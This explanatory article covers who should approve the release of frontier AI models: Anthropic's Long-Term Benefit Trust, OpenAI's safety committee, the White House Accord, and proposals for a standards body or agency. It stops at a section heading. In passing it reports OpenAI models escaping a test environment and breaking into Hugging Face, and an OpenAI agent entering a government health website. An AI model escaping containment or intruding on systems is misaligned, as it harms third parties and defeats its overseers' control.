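# Deciding on the release of a powerful AI system by council: who gets a seat, who gets a veto and how disagreement is settled

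## What it means to put an AI system behind a council

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would bar a company from deploying its most capable systems until a council of several parties has approved them. The council would hear evidence about a system, then vote to withhold it, release it, or release it with conditions. The proposals otherwise differ widely, including on who sits on the council, how it votes, and whether the company must obey its decision.

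In 2026, the companies that build these systems made such decisions alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld its Mythos model because it might help cyberattackers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in the company's own rulebook and needed stronger safeguards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards.

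Many critics object less to these choices than to who made them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, granted that withholding Mythos might be responsible but objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, had already argued that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". OpenAI, for example, wrote the rulebook, applied it to Astra and, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, was rewriting it while Astra neared the threshold.

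Unease has also spread inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. Legislation may follow. Democrats take over both houses of the US Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, treated this as a likely turning point after a long stall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

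### The terms

The *developer* is the company or project that builds an AI system and controls it before release. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *Deployment* means putting a system to use. It is *external* when outsiders use the system and *internal* when only the developer does, for example to write its own software or run research.

The difference between internal and external deployment matters because a rule that covers only external deployment would not apply to a model kept inside the company. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026), employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, and an Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

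A *gate* is a rule that nobody may use a system until a named body has approved it. The *council* is the group of people or parties that gives or refuses this approval, whether it is officially called a board, committee or commission. A *constituency* is a group whose interests a council member represents, such as a country or a profession. A decision is *binding* if the developer must obey it and *advisory* if the developer may set it aside. A *veto* is the power of one member or bloc to stop a decision that the others support. The *default outcome* is what happens if the council doesn't reach a decision in time.

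OpenAI's rules of December 2023 illustrate several of these terms. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* (2023) described them, an advisory group studied safety reports and sent recommendations upward, the chief executive and his team decided on release, and the board of directors could reverse their decision. The executives' decision stood if the directors failed to agree or never met, so the board's power was not a gate in the strict sense.

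### One release decision, step by step

When a developer wants to sell access to a newly trained frontier model, something has to bring the case before the council. One possible trigger is a capability threshold, like the one OpenAI applied to Astra. Under that threshold, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Somebody has to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold, and in Astra's case that was the developer. A council that convenes only when the developer reports a crossing depends on the developer's honesty. The alternative is to tie review to a stage of development, which is easier to check. OpenAI already requires an internal safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.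 Amodei would have the law require a risk assessment earlier, when training starts.

Next comes the evidence. When OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, it named four kinds of material for them to examine, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* (2026) listed:

- safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use;
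- the most important safeguards;
- the model's capabilities in chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement;
- serious incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

Some of these evaluations could take weeks or months, so a council with a short deadline would have to vote before they were finished.

Much of the information a council relies on comes from the party that wants approval. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, deliver it late or bury it in long documents. They advise boards to check it against what internal and outside auditors and employees say, while noting that whistleblowers can be too pessimistic. This concern also affects who may speak to the board. A board could invite an engineer from the developer's safety team to interpret an outside audit,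 or ask experts for advice and even give them a vote on that one question.

The members then vote, and the result can depend on the details of the voting rules. If a ten-member council needs a majority of all its members, a motion needs six votes. If it needs a majority of those present and seven turn up, four are enough. A *supermajority* is a required share larger than half, so a two-thirds rule on a ten-member council means seven votes. Schuett and colleagues caution that a high voting threshold, or a high *quorum* (the minimum number who must take part), can bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the default outcome. If release needs the council's approval, a deadlock blocks it, whereas under OpenAI's 2023 rules a deadlocked board would have allowed the release to go ahead.

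Approval can carry conditions. The council might require the developer to keep the model on its own servers, where the developer can check who its customers are and cut some of them off. It might order a *staged release*, in which a few vetted users get the system first and access widens later. It might also impose a waiting period. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei's outline would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, a period which a regulator could extend.

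A council's decision needs someone to enforce it. If the council's power rests on a contract with the developer, the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach. A state can do more, though it may choose to limit its own powers. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026) reported that, under a draft bill Anthropic took to Congress, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of roughly 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* (2026) added that evaluators under the Commerce Department would judge whether these conditions held, only that department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. This is close to the opposite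 of requiring approval before release, since the developer could release the model unless the government won in court.

The council may also need to reopen its decision. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that regulators should be able to have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model falls short of high safety standards. Reversal is feasible while the model runs on the developer's servers, but close to impossible once the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone may have copied them. A system may also change gradually after release. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026), points out that a routine update or a new integration can change what a system does without triggering a new review, and she wants boards to treat such changes as possible grounds for a review.

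### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote for companies that want to set up an ethics board, which they define broadly as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. They divide the design of a board into five choices.

The first is what the board is responsible for. It could

- advise the company's directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships, and fundraising or mergers;
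- oversee model releases and the publication of research;
- support risk assessments;
- review the company's risk management;
- interpret its ethics principles;
- act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

A board can take on several of these responsibilities, but it is a release council only if it oversees releases. That oversight can range from writing a general release policy to reviewing each model, much as a university's review board approves each study on human subjects.

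Legally, a board can be external or internal to the company. An external board is a separate nonprofit or for-profit entity that deals with the company under a contract, or the company can contract directly with the individual members. An internal board is a permanent team or a part-time committee of employees. According to Schuett and colleagues, an external board can bind the company and is more independent, but it learns less about what goes on inside, and few companies will want one. An internal board learns more, but senior management can disband it. Either kind can set up committees, such as a standing one for deployments, or send members to sit in on the company's teams.

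The directors can appoint the first members or leave that to a formation committee, and either the board or the company can choose later members. Members leave when their term ends, when they resign or when they are removed. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and never because of how a member decided a case. Most of the boards they looked at had between 10 and 20 members. Companies should weigh candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public reputation. Poorly chosen first members can end a council early. Google closed its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, after two controversial appointments led to internal petitions. Members may work full-time or an hour or two a week, and they may be unpaid, reimbursed for expenses or salaried. Axon, a maker of police equipment, held two official board meetings a year and paid members $5,000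 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A board on that schedule would probably struggle to work through months of evidence on a frontier model.

The fourth choice, decision-making, covers more than the majorities and quorums described above. All members may vote, or only those on the relevant committee. Votes may count equally, or members may use *quadratic voting*, which lets them show how strongly they care as well as which side they take. A board also needs rules on abstention, proxies, minutes and who can call a meeting; if only the company can call one, the board cannot respond to an emergency. The rules must also make clear whether the board's decisions bind the company. Schuett and colleagues think an internal board's decisions can hardly ever do so. With an external board, the contract can still let the company's directors override a decision, for instance by a majority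 as large as the board's own. When they wrote, the only ethics board they knew of with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board. It rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, which are far easier to restore or take down than a frontier model.

Finally, a board needs money, information and outside expertise. Budgets ranged from almost nothing to $20 million a year for Meta's board. Meta pays this through a trust several years in advance so that it cannot use the money as leverage. A board can get information from the company or through its own enquiries, and expertise by hiring law, consulting or audit firms or working with academics. Schuett and colleagues considered public funding implausible. That is a fair assumption for a company's board, but a council that answers to governments could plausibly receive public money.

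The paper lists options and gives reasons for them, but has few examples. It describes an ethics board as a layer of defence on top of a company's other checks. More would depend on a council that decides whether to release a system, so a mistake in any of the five choices would do more harm.

### Two bodies that do different work

A release council decides whether a particular model may go into use. People sometimes confuse it with a body that writes a model's values. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, among them honesty and faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) compared the Spec with the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to shape Claude. A release council could refuse a model even if nobody faults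 its written values, because a model may not follow them. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

Routine compliance committees are more common than release councils. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) describes company ethics committees that draft guidelines, review projects, make recommendations and look into complaints. Most of this work concerns ordinary business uses of AI, and the committee usually just gives advice. It becomes a release council only if the company needs its consent to proceed.

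### Who should hold the gate

There are five main answers.

1. The developer's own board should hold it, with the power to overrule executives that OpenAI's directors received in 2023.
2. An outside regulator should hold it, either a government agency on the lines of the US Federal Aviation Administration, as Amodei proposed, or a standards body like FINRA, through which American brokers police themselves under government supervision, an option that Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) examined and that the leading companies reportedly plan, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
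3. A group of states should hold it, an idea with some official support since the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
4. The public and affected groups should share in it, since the risks fall on everyone and, as OpenAI wrote of self-improving AI in a post that Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quoted, whether to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices".
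5. No council should hold it, whether because the most powerful systems call for an outright ban and case-by-case approval would only give dangerous work a "stamp of approval", as critics argued in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), or because coordinated limits would entrench the companies already in front, as smaller rivals complained in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

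## The case for a council inside the company

A company's board of directors can already stop a release without a new law or a judge's approval, because it oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a government would have to win in federal court before it could stop a release. The board's existing power is the main argument for letting it decide. The other arguments concern information, speed and the duties that company law can place on directors.

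A developer learns most of what a council needs to know about a frontier model over months of training and testing. Its directors can ask for that information and postpone the decision until they have it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. He said that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), an assessment by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. A board's authority also covers training and internal deployment. When Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing.

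A board can also act quickly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal safety group can fast-track a report if a severe risk develops suddenly. An agency with formal hearings, or a council of states, would struggle to move as fast. Detailed outside rules may also go out of date. National Law Review argued that a legal requirement to have effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than one that specifies how a company must build its models.

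Ordinary company law gives directors reason to put stockholders ahead of the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the problem as one of *externalities*, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people who never agreed to it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company for better terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so no way to charge it for harm. Anthropic expected AI to have larger externalities than any earlier technology and the law to lag behind them, so it thought the company's own governance was worth changing.

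Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both now *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This lets directors put safety ahead of revenue, but it gives the public no way to hold them to account if they don't, so each company has added its own mechanism for doing so.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds Class T shares, which have no economic value but carry the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two and then three. The board now has seven members, according to UA.News'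 *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, and CNA reported in October 2026 that the Trust has the power to appoint a majority, which means at least four.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company.

Only one founding trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust remains. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that the Trust had lost its two AI safety experts, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, without replacing them. CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reported that two more founding trustees finished their terms in January 2026, when Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke, who led the US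 Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

By October Cuéllar was no longer on the list of trustees. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two vacancies that month. The other trustees are Bernanke; Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The fifth seat appears to be empty, and none of the four became known for work on AI safety, so the concern raised in the LessWrong post still applies.

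The Trust cannot block a release. Anthropic expected the board to keep making the major decisions, and the Trust's shares entitle it only to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either. Trustees who wanted to stop a model would first have to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new directors could then order the chief executive to hold the model back or replace him, but the model might already be in use by then.

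The trustees' power over board seats may matter more as a threat than in use. Directors who owe their seats to the trustees have a reason to consider the trustees' view before acting, and this is how Anthropic meant the arrangement to work. The Trust was meant to ensure, for instance, that the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Four or five part-time trustees could plausibly maintain that incentive, but they would find it much harder to judge every model themselves.

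Stockholders keep some power over the arrangement. NDTV Profit reported that the share structure Anthropic set out for its planned stock market listing gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic said it included this "failsafe" because the Trust is an experiment and might need repair.

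The LessWrong post described the supermajority rule as a way for stockholders to overrule the trustees. It also relayed a statement that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, own no voting shares and so could not join a supermajority. If the founders' new votes count towards the total, no supermajority could form without them, and outside investors could not overrule the trustees as long as the founders supported the Trust.

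### From safety report to board at OpenAI

OpenAI's procedure applies to each frontier model that the company plans to release, and to AI agents that it will use only internally if they substantially advance what such systems can do. OpenAI describes the following steps.

1. The company runs a set of largely automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a risk threshold or needs deeper study.
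2. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It matches each with safeguards, gives evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk.
3. The group recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited deployment.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to go ahead. He may accept the remaining risk.
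5. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and the chair can settle any question for the group. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. Everyone with a formal role before the fifth step therefore answers to the chief executive.

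The board committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object on conditions recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the business. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them.
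- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and it can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
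- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings he may attend. Within a year, at least one more director was to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, and give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission. Senior executives meet his office every quarter.

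Kolter told SecurityWeek that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* had announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. OpenAI could have withdrawn that power by itself, but the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

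It is still unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent before each release. An approval right implies that OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee agrees. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, the chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it. That document predates the restructuring, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, still refers readers to it for the release procedure. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which is weaker wording than an approval right.

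Kolter mentioned a "final review" in his testimony, so the committee probably sees important models before they are released. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", a complaint made in Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework could settle the question.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It extends board oversight to companies that have neither a trust nor a controlling nonprofit. According to National Law Review, each company commits itself to four layers of control:

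1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or break into computer systems unprompted;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well;
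4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar layers, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. In an AI company, the fourth layer would bring bad test results to directors even if executives were in a hurry to launch. The accord doesn't specify how the directors' committee should operate or what it must do about a serious finding, so the committee could read an alarming audit, ask for repairs and let the release proceed.

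The auditor's position is uncertain too. The accord has no standards for who qualifies or what they must test, and it does not require companies to publish the results. A company may hire and pay its own auditor. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they carry no penalties and no agency supervises them. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. A law that copied them unchanged would require companies to hear about dangers but would not require anyone's approval before release.

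OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could perhaps serve as its fourth layer. Anthropic would need a committee of directors in addition to its Trust, which can't fill that role because it is outside the board.

### Appointment, dismissal and consent

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's safety committee | The accord's board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Trustees elect new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust elects a majority of the directors. | The nonprofit's board, from among its own directors. | The company. |
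| Who can dismiss? | The Trust can remove the directors it elected. A stockholder supermajority can change the Trust itself. | The nonprofit's board, which must notify California's attorney general if it materially changes the committee's authority. | The accord sets no rule, which leaves it to the company. |
| Is consent needed before release? | No. | Apparently yes under the 2025 memorandum. Under OpenAI's published procedure, the board can only reverse a decision. | No. |

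OpenAI's committee comes closest to a release council, because it can stop the release of a particular model. Anthropic better protects the people who decide, because stockholders have no vote on the directors whom the Trust elects. In an ordinary company, directors who block a profitable model may lose their seats at the next stockholders' vote. A company could combine the two by having financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board and requiring that board to approve every frontier model before release. Neither company has published such a requirement.

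The accord's committee is the weakest of the three on every row of the table. Its advantage is that six companies have signed up to it, including competitors that might otherwise profit from another company's caution.

### Nobody outside the company has a seat

The main objection to all three arrangements is that the people who would bear the risk have no part in the decision. Anthropic's reasoning about externalities strengthens this objection. If the public suffers because it cannot bargain with the company, it is odd to let the company choose who bargains for the public. Yet Anthropic's board selected the first trustees, and the company has had a say in choosing later ones.

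At OpenAI, there is little separation between the overseers and the people they oversee. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone. The others sat on both boards, and so on both sides of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Two recently added directors run companies that OpenAI features as customers on its website. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired staff to help them oversee the business.

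Events in the summer of 2026 also weakened the claim that insiders are better informed. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had gone public. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the board committee about the earlier warning signs. A board has better access to information than an outsider, but that access helps only if employees recognise a danger and report it upwards.

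The companies reply that independence matters more than representation. Anthropic's trustees have no shares that could lose value if a release were delayed, and OpenAI's directors must set investors' interests aside when they decide on safety. Directors who serve on both OpenAI boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. The companies also reply that outsiders already contribute as experts and evaluators, and as auditors under the accord. This role is modest, since OpenAI states in the Frontier Governance Framework only that it "may" seek outside advice, and advisers have no vote.

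The companies also deny wanting the final say. After Trump issued an executive order on AI in June 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions with broad stakeholder input (Fortune, 2026). When Anthropic introduced its Trust, it said it was not yet ready to present the design as an example for others. On this view, an internal council is a temporary measure until adequate laws are in place.

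These replies answer the charge of self-interest better than that of exclusion. A trustee without shares can resist investors, but people outside the company did not choose that trustee and cannot remove one who gets a decision wrong. The internal council's main strengths are that it can intervene during training and act within hours. These strengths justify keeping one whatever else governments build, but they don't show that its approval should be sufficient. So far, California's attorney general comes closest to holding an outside seat. The attorney general receives notices, meets regularly with OpenAI and can sue the company, but has no vote on any model.

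## The case for an outside regulator: an expert standards body or a government agency

Anthropic withheld Mythos without any regulator asking it to. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model, so the public had reason to feel relieved but not protected. Many people conclude that release decisions need an outside regulator, a permanent body of specialists that tests frontier models and has some power over their release.

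Supporters of an outside regulator argue that a developer should not be the only judge of the evidence, because it can profit from a release that harms other people. Concern about such externalities also led Anthropic to create its Trust. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

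The tests also require specialists with enough computing power to try a large model on many tasks and enough skill to draw out abilities that ordinary users would never see. Some testers need security clearance, because governments classify much of what a tester must know to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company's part-time directors would rarely have the skill or the clearance.

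One difficulty for an outside regulator is that much of the expertise is inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The regulator can know less than the developer, as long as it knows enough to catch a false or careless claim. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to get anyone's approval before releasing a model.

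People who want to go further than California disagree about who should hold the authority. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both wanted Washington to regulate them and differed mainly on who should do it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. AI companies would likewise pay most of the new body's costs, because it would need to attract first-rate technical staff and buy computing power for large-scale tests.

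Hassabis wrote that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. The plan that Axios described would have a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis did not specify the number of seats, who would fill them or how the board would vote. A majority of independent members protects the public only if somebody other than the companies decides who counts as independent.

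The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The developer of a frontier-class model would hand it over for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get around safety restrictions, and signs of deception. On matters of national security, they would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, whose work includes weapons research.

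Hassabis wanted the body to revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model to do well on the tests without making it safer.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis expected this requirement to follow quickly, but he left open who would decide whether the tests met that standard. If the board decided, its industry members would have a say in when their own obligation began. If Congress decided, the timing would depend on a legislature that has struggled to pass any AI law.

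Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted that a voluntary stage would achieve much. According to TechCentral, he compared it with the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. He thought those bodies worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced real consequences. Hassabis was counting on prestige instead, and told Axios that being tested would mark a company as important. Prestige might persuade a company to submit a model, but it gives the company little reason to hold back a model that fails.

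### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of the plan within a day of its publication. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after publication that the White House was considering a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

The government's part in the plan then stalled, which Stan attributed to a draft executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting by 李, added that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

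The three companies went ahead, and OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

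According to 李, the Authority would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before deployment;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests them, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that industry insiders think CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models. Insiders have an interest in saying so, because weaknesses at CAISI strengthen the case for a private tester.

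The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive. While he was the White House's senior AI adviser, a post he held until the end of June, he told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. Other names under discussion included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser. Some of the people on the list had not yet heard from the companies.

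As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Authority had launched, that anyone had taken a board seat or that the founders had settled its enforcement powers. It was also unclear who would join. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold.

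The Authority as planned would be funded like FINRA but without the SEC's supervision. It also could not make testing compulsory unless Congress or the administration later gave it a way to do so. A company that disliked a finding could presumably ignore it or leave. Certifying auditors might be the Authority's most useful task, because the White House Accord does not specify who qualifies as one. But according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, so the first auditors may start work before the Authority has certified anyone.

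### Amodei's agency

Amodei published his alternative, a regulator with the power to block models, on 10 June 2026, a month before Hassabis's essay. He had not always wanted one. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and a law written then might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Amodei thought Mythos had shown the danger was real, and that it was time for binding rules.

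Under his proposal, developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to a qualified outside tester. The tester would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could bring about the other three sooner. If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could "block or deter" deployment. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report incidents promptly.

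Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private experts could therefore do the technical work under either his plan or Hassabis's. Amodei's plan adds a legal power over companies that never agreed to take part. Without that power, a standards body could do little about a developer that refused to join.

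Hassabis's plan is stricter, though, about what happens by default. In its final stage, if the industry-funded body's tests ever became compulsory, a developer could not deploy a frontier model in the United States until the model had passed them. Amodei's list of powers lets the government block a model after finding an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the release goes ahead if the government finds nothing or fails to decide. Anthropic's draft bill would make a release even harder to block by requiring the government to prove its case in court.

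Congress has created neither a standards body nor an agency to regulate the release of powerful AI systems. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) noted a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan called the Great American AI Act. Other bills would require evaluations before deployment or allow a dangerous system to be suspended. Tam wrote in *United States* in late November that none had become law.

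After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for a new regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties, which include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents, but not approval before release. The government has not yet published a draft law or decided which models it would cover.

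### What the US government did in the summer of 2026

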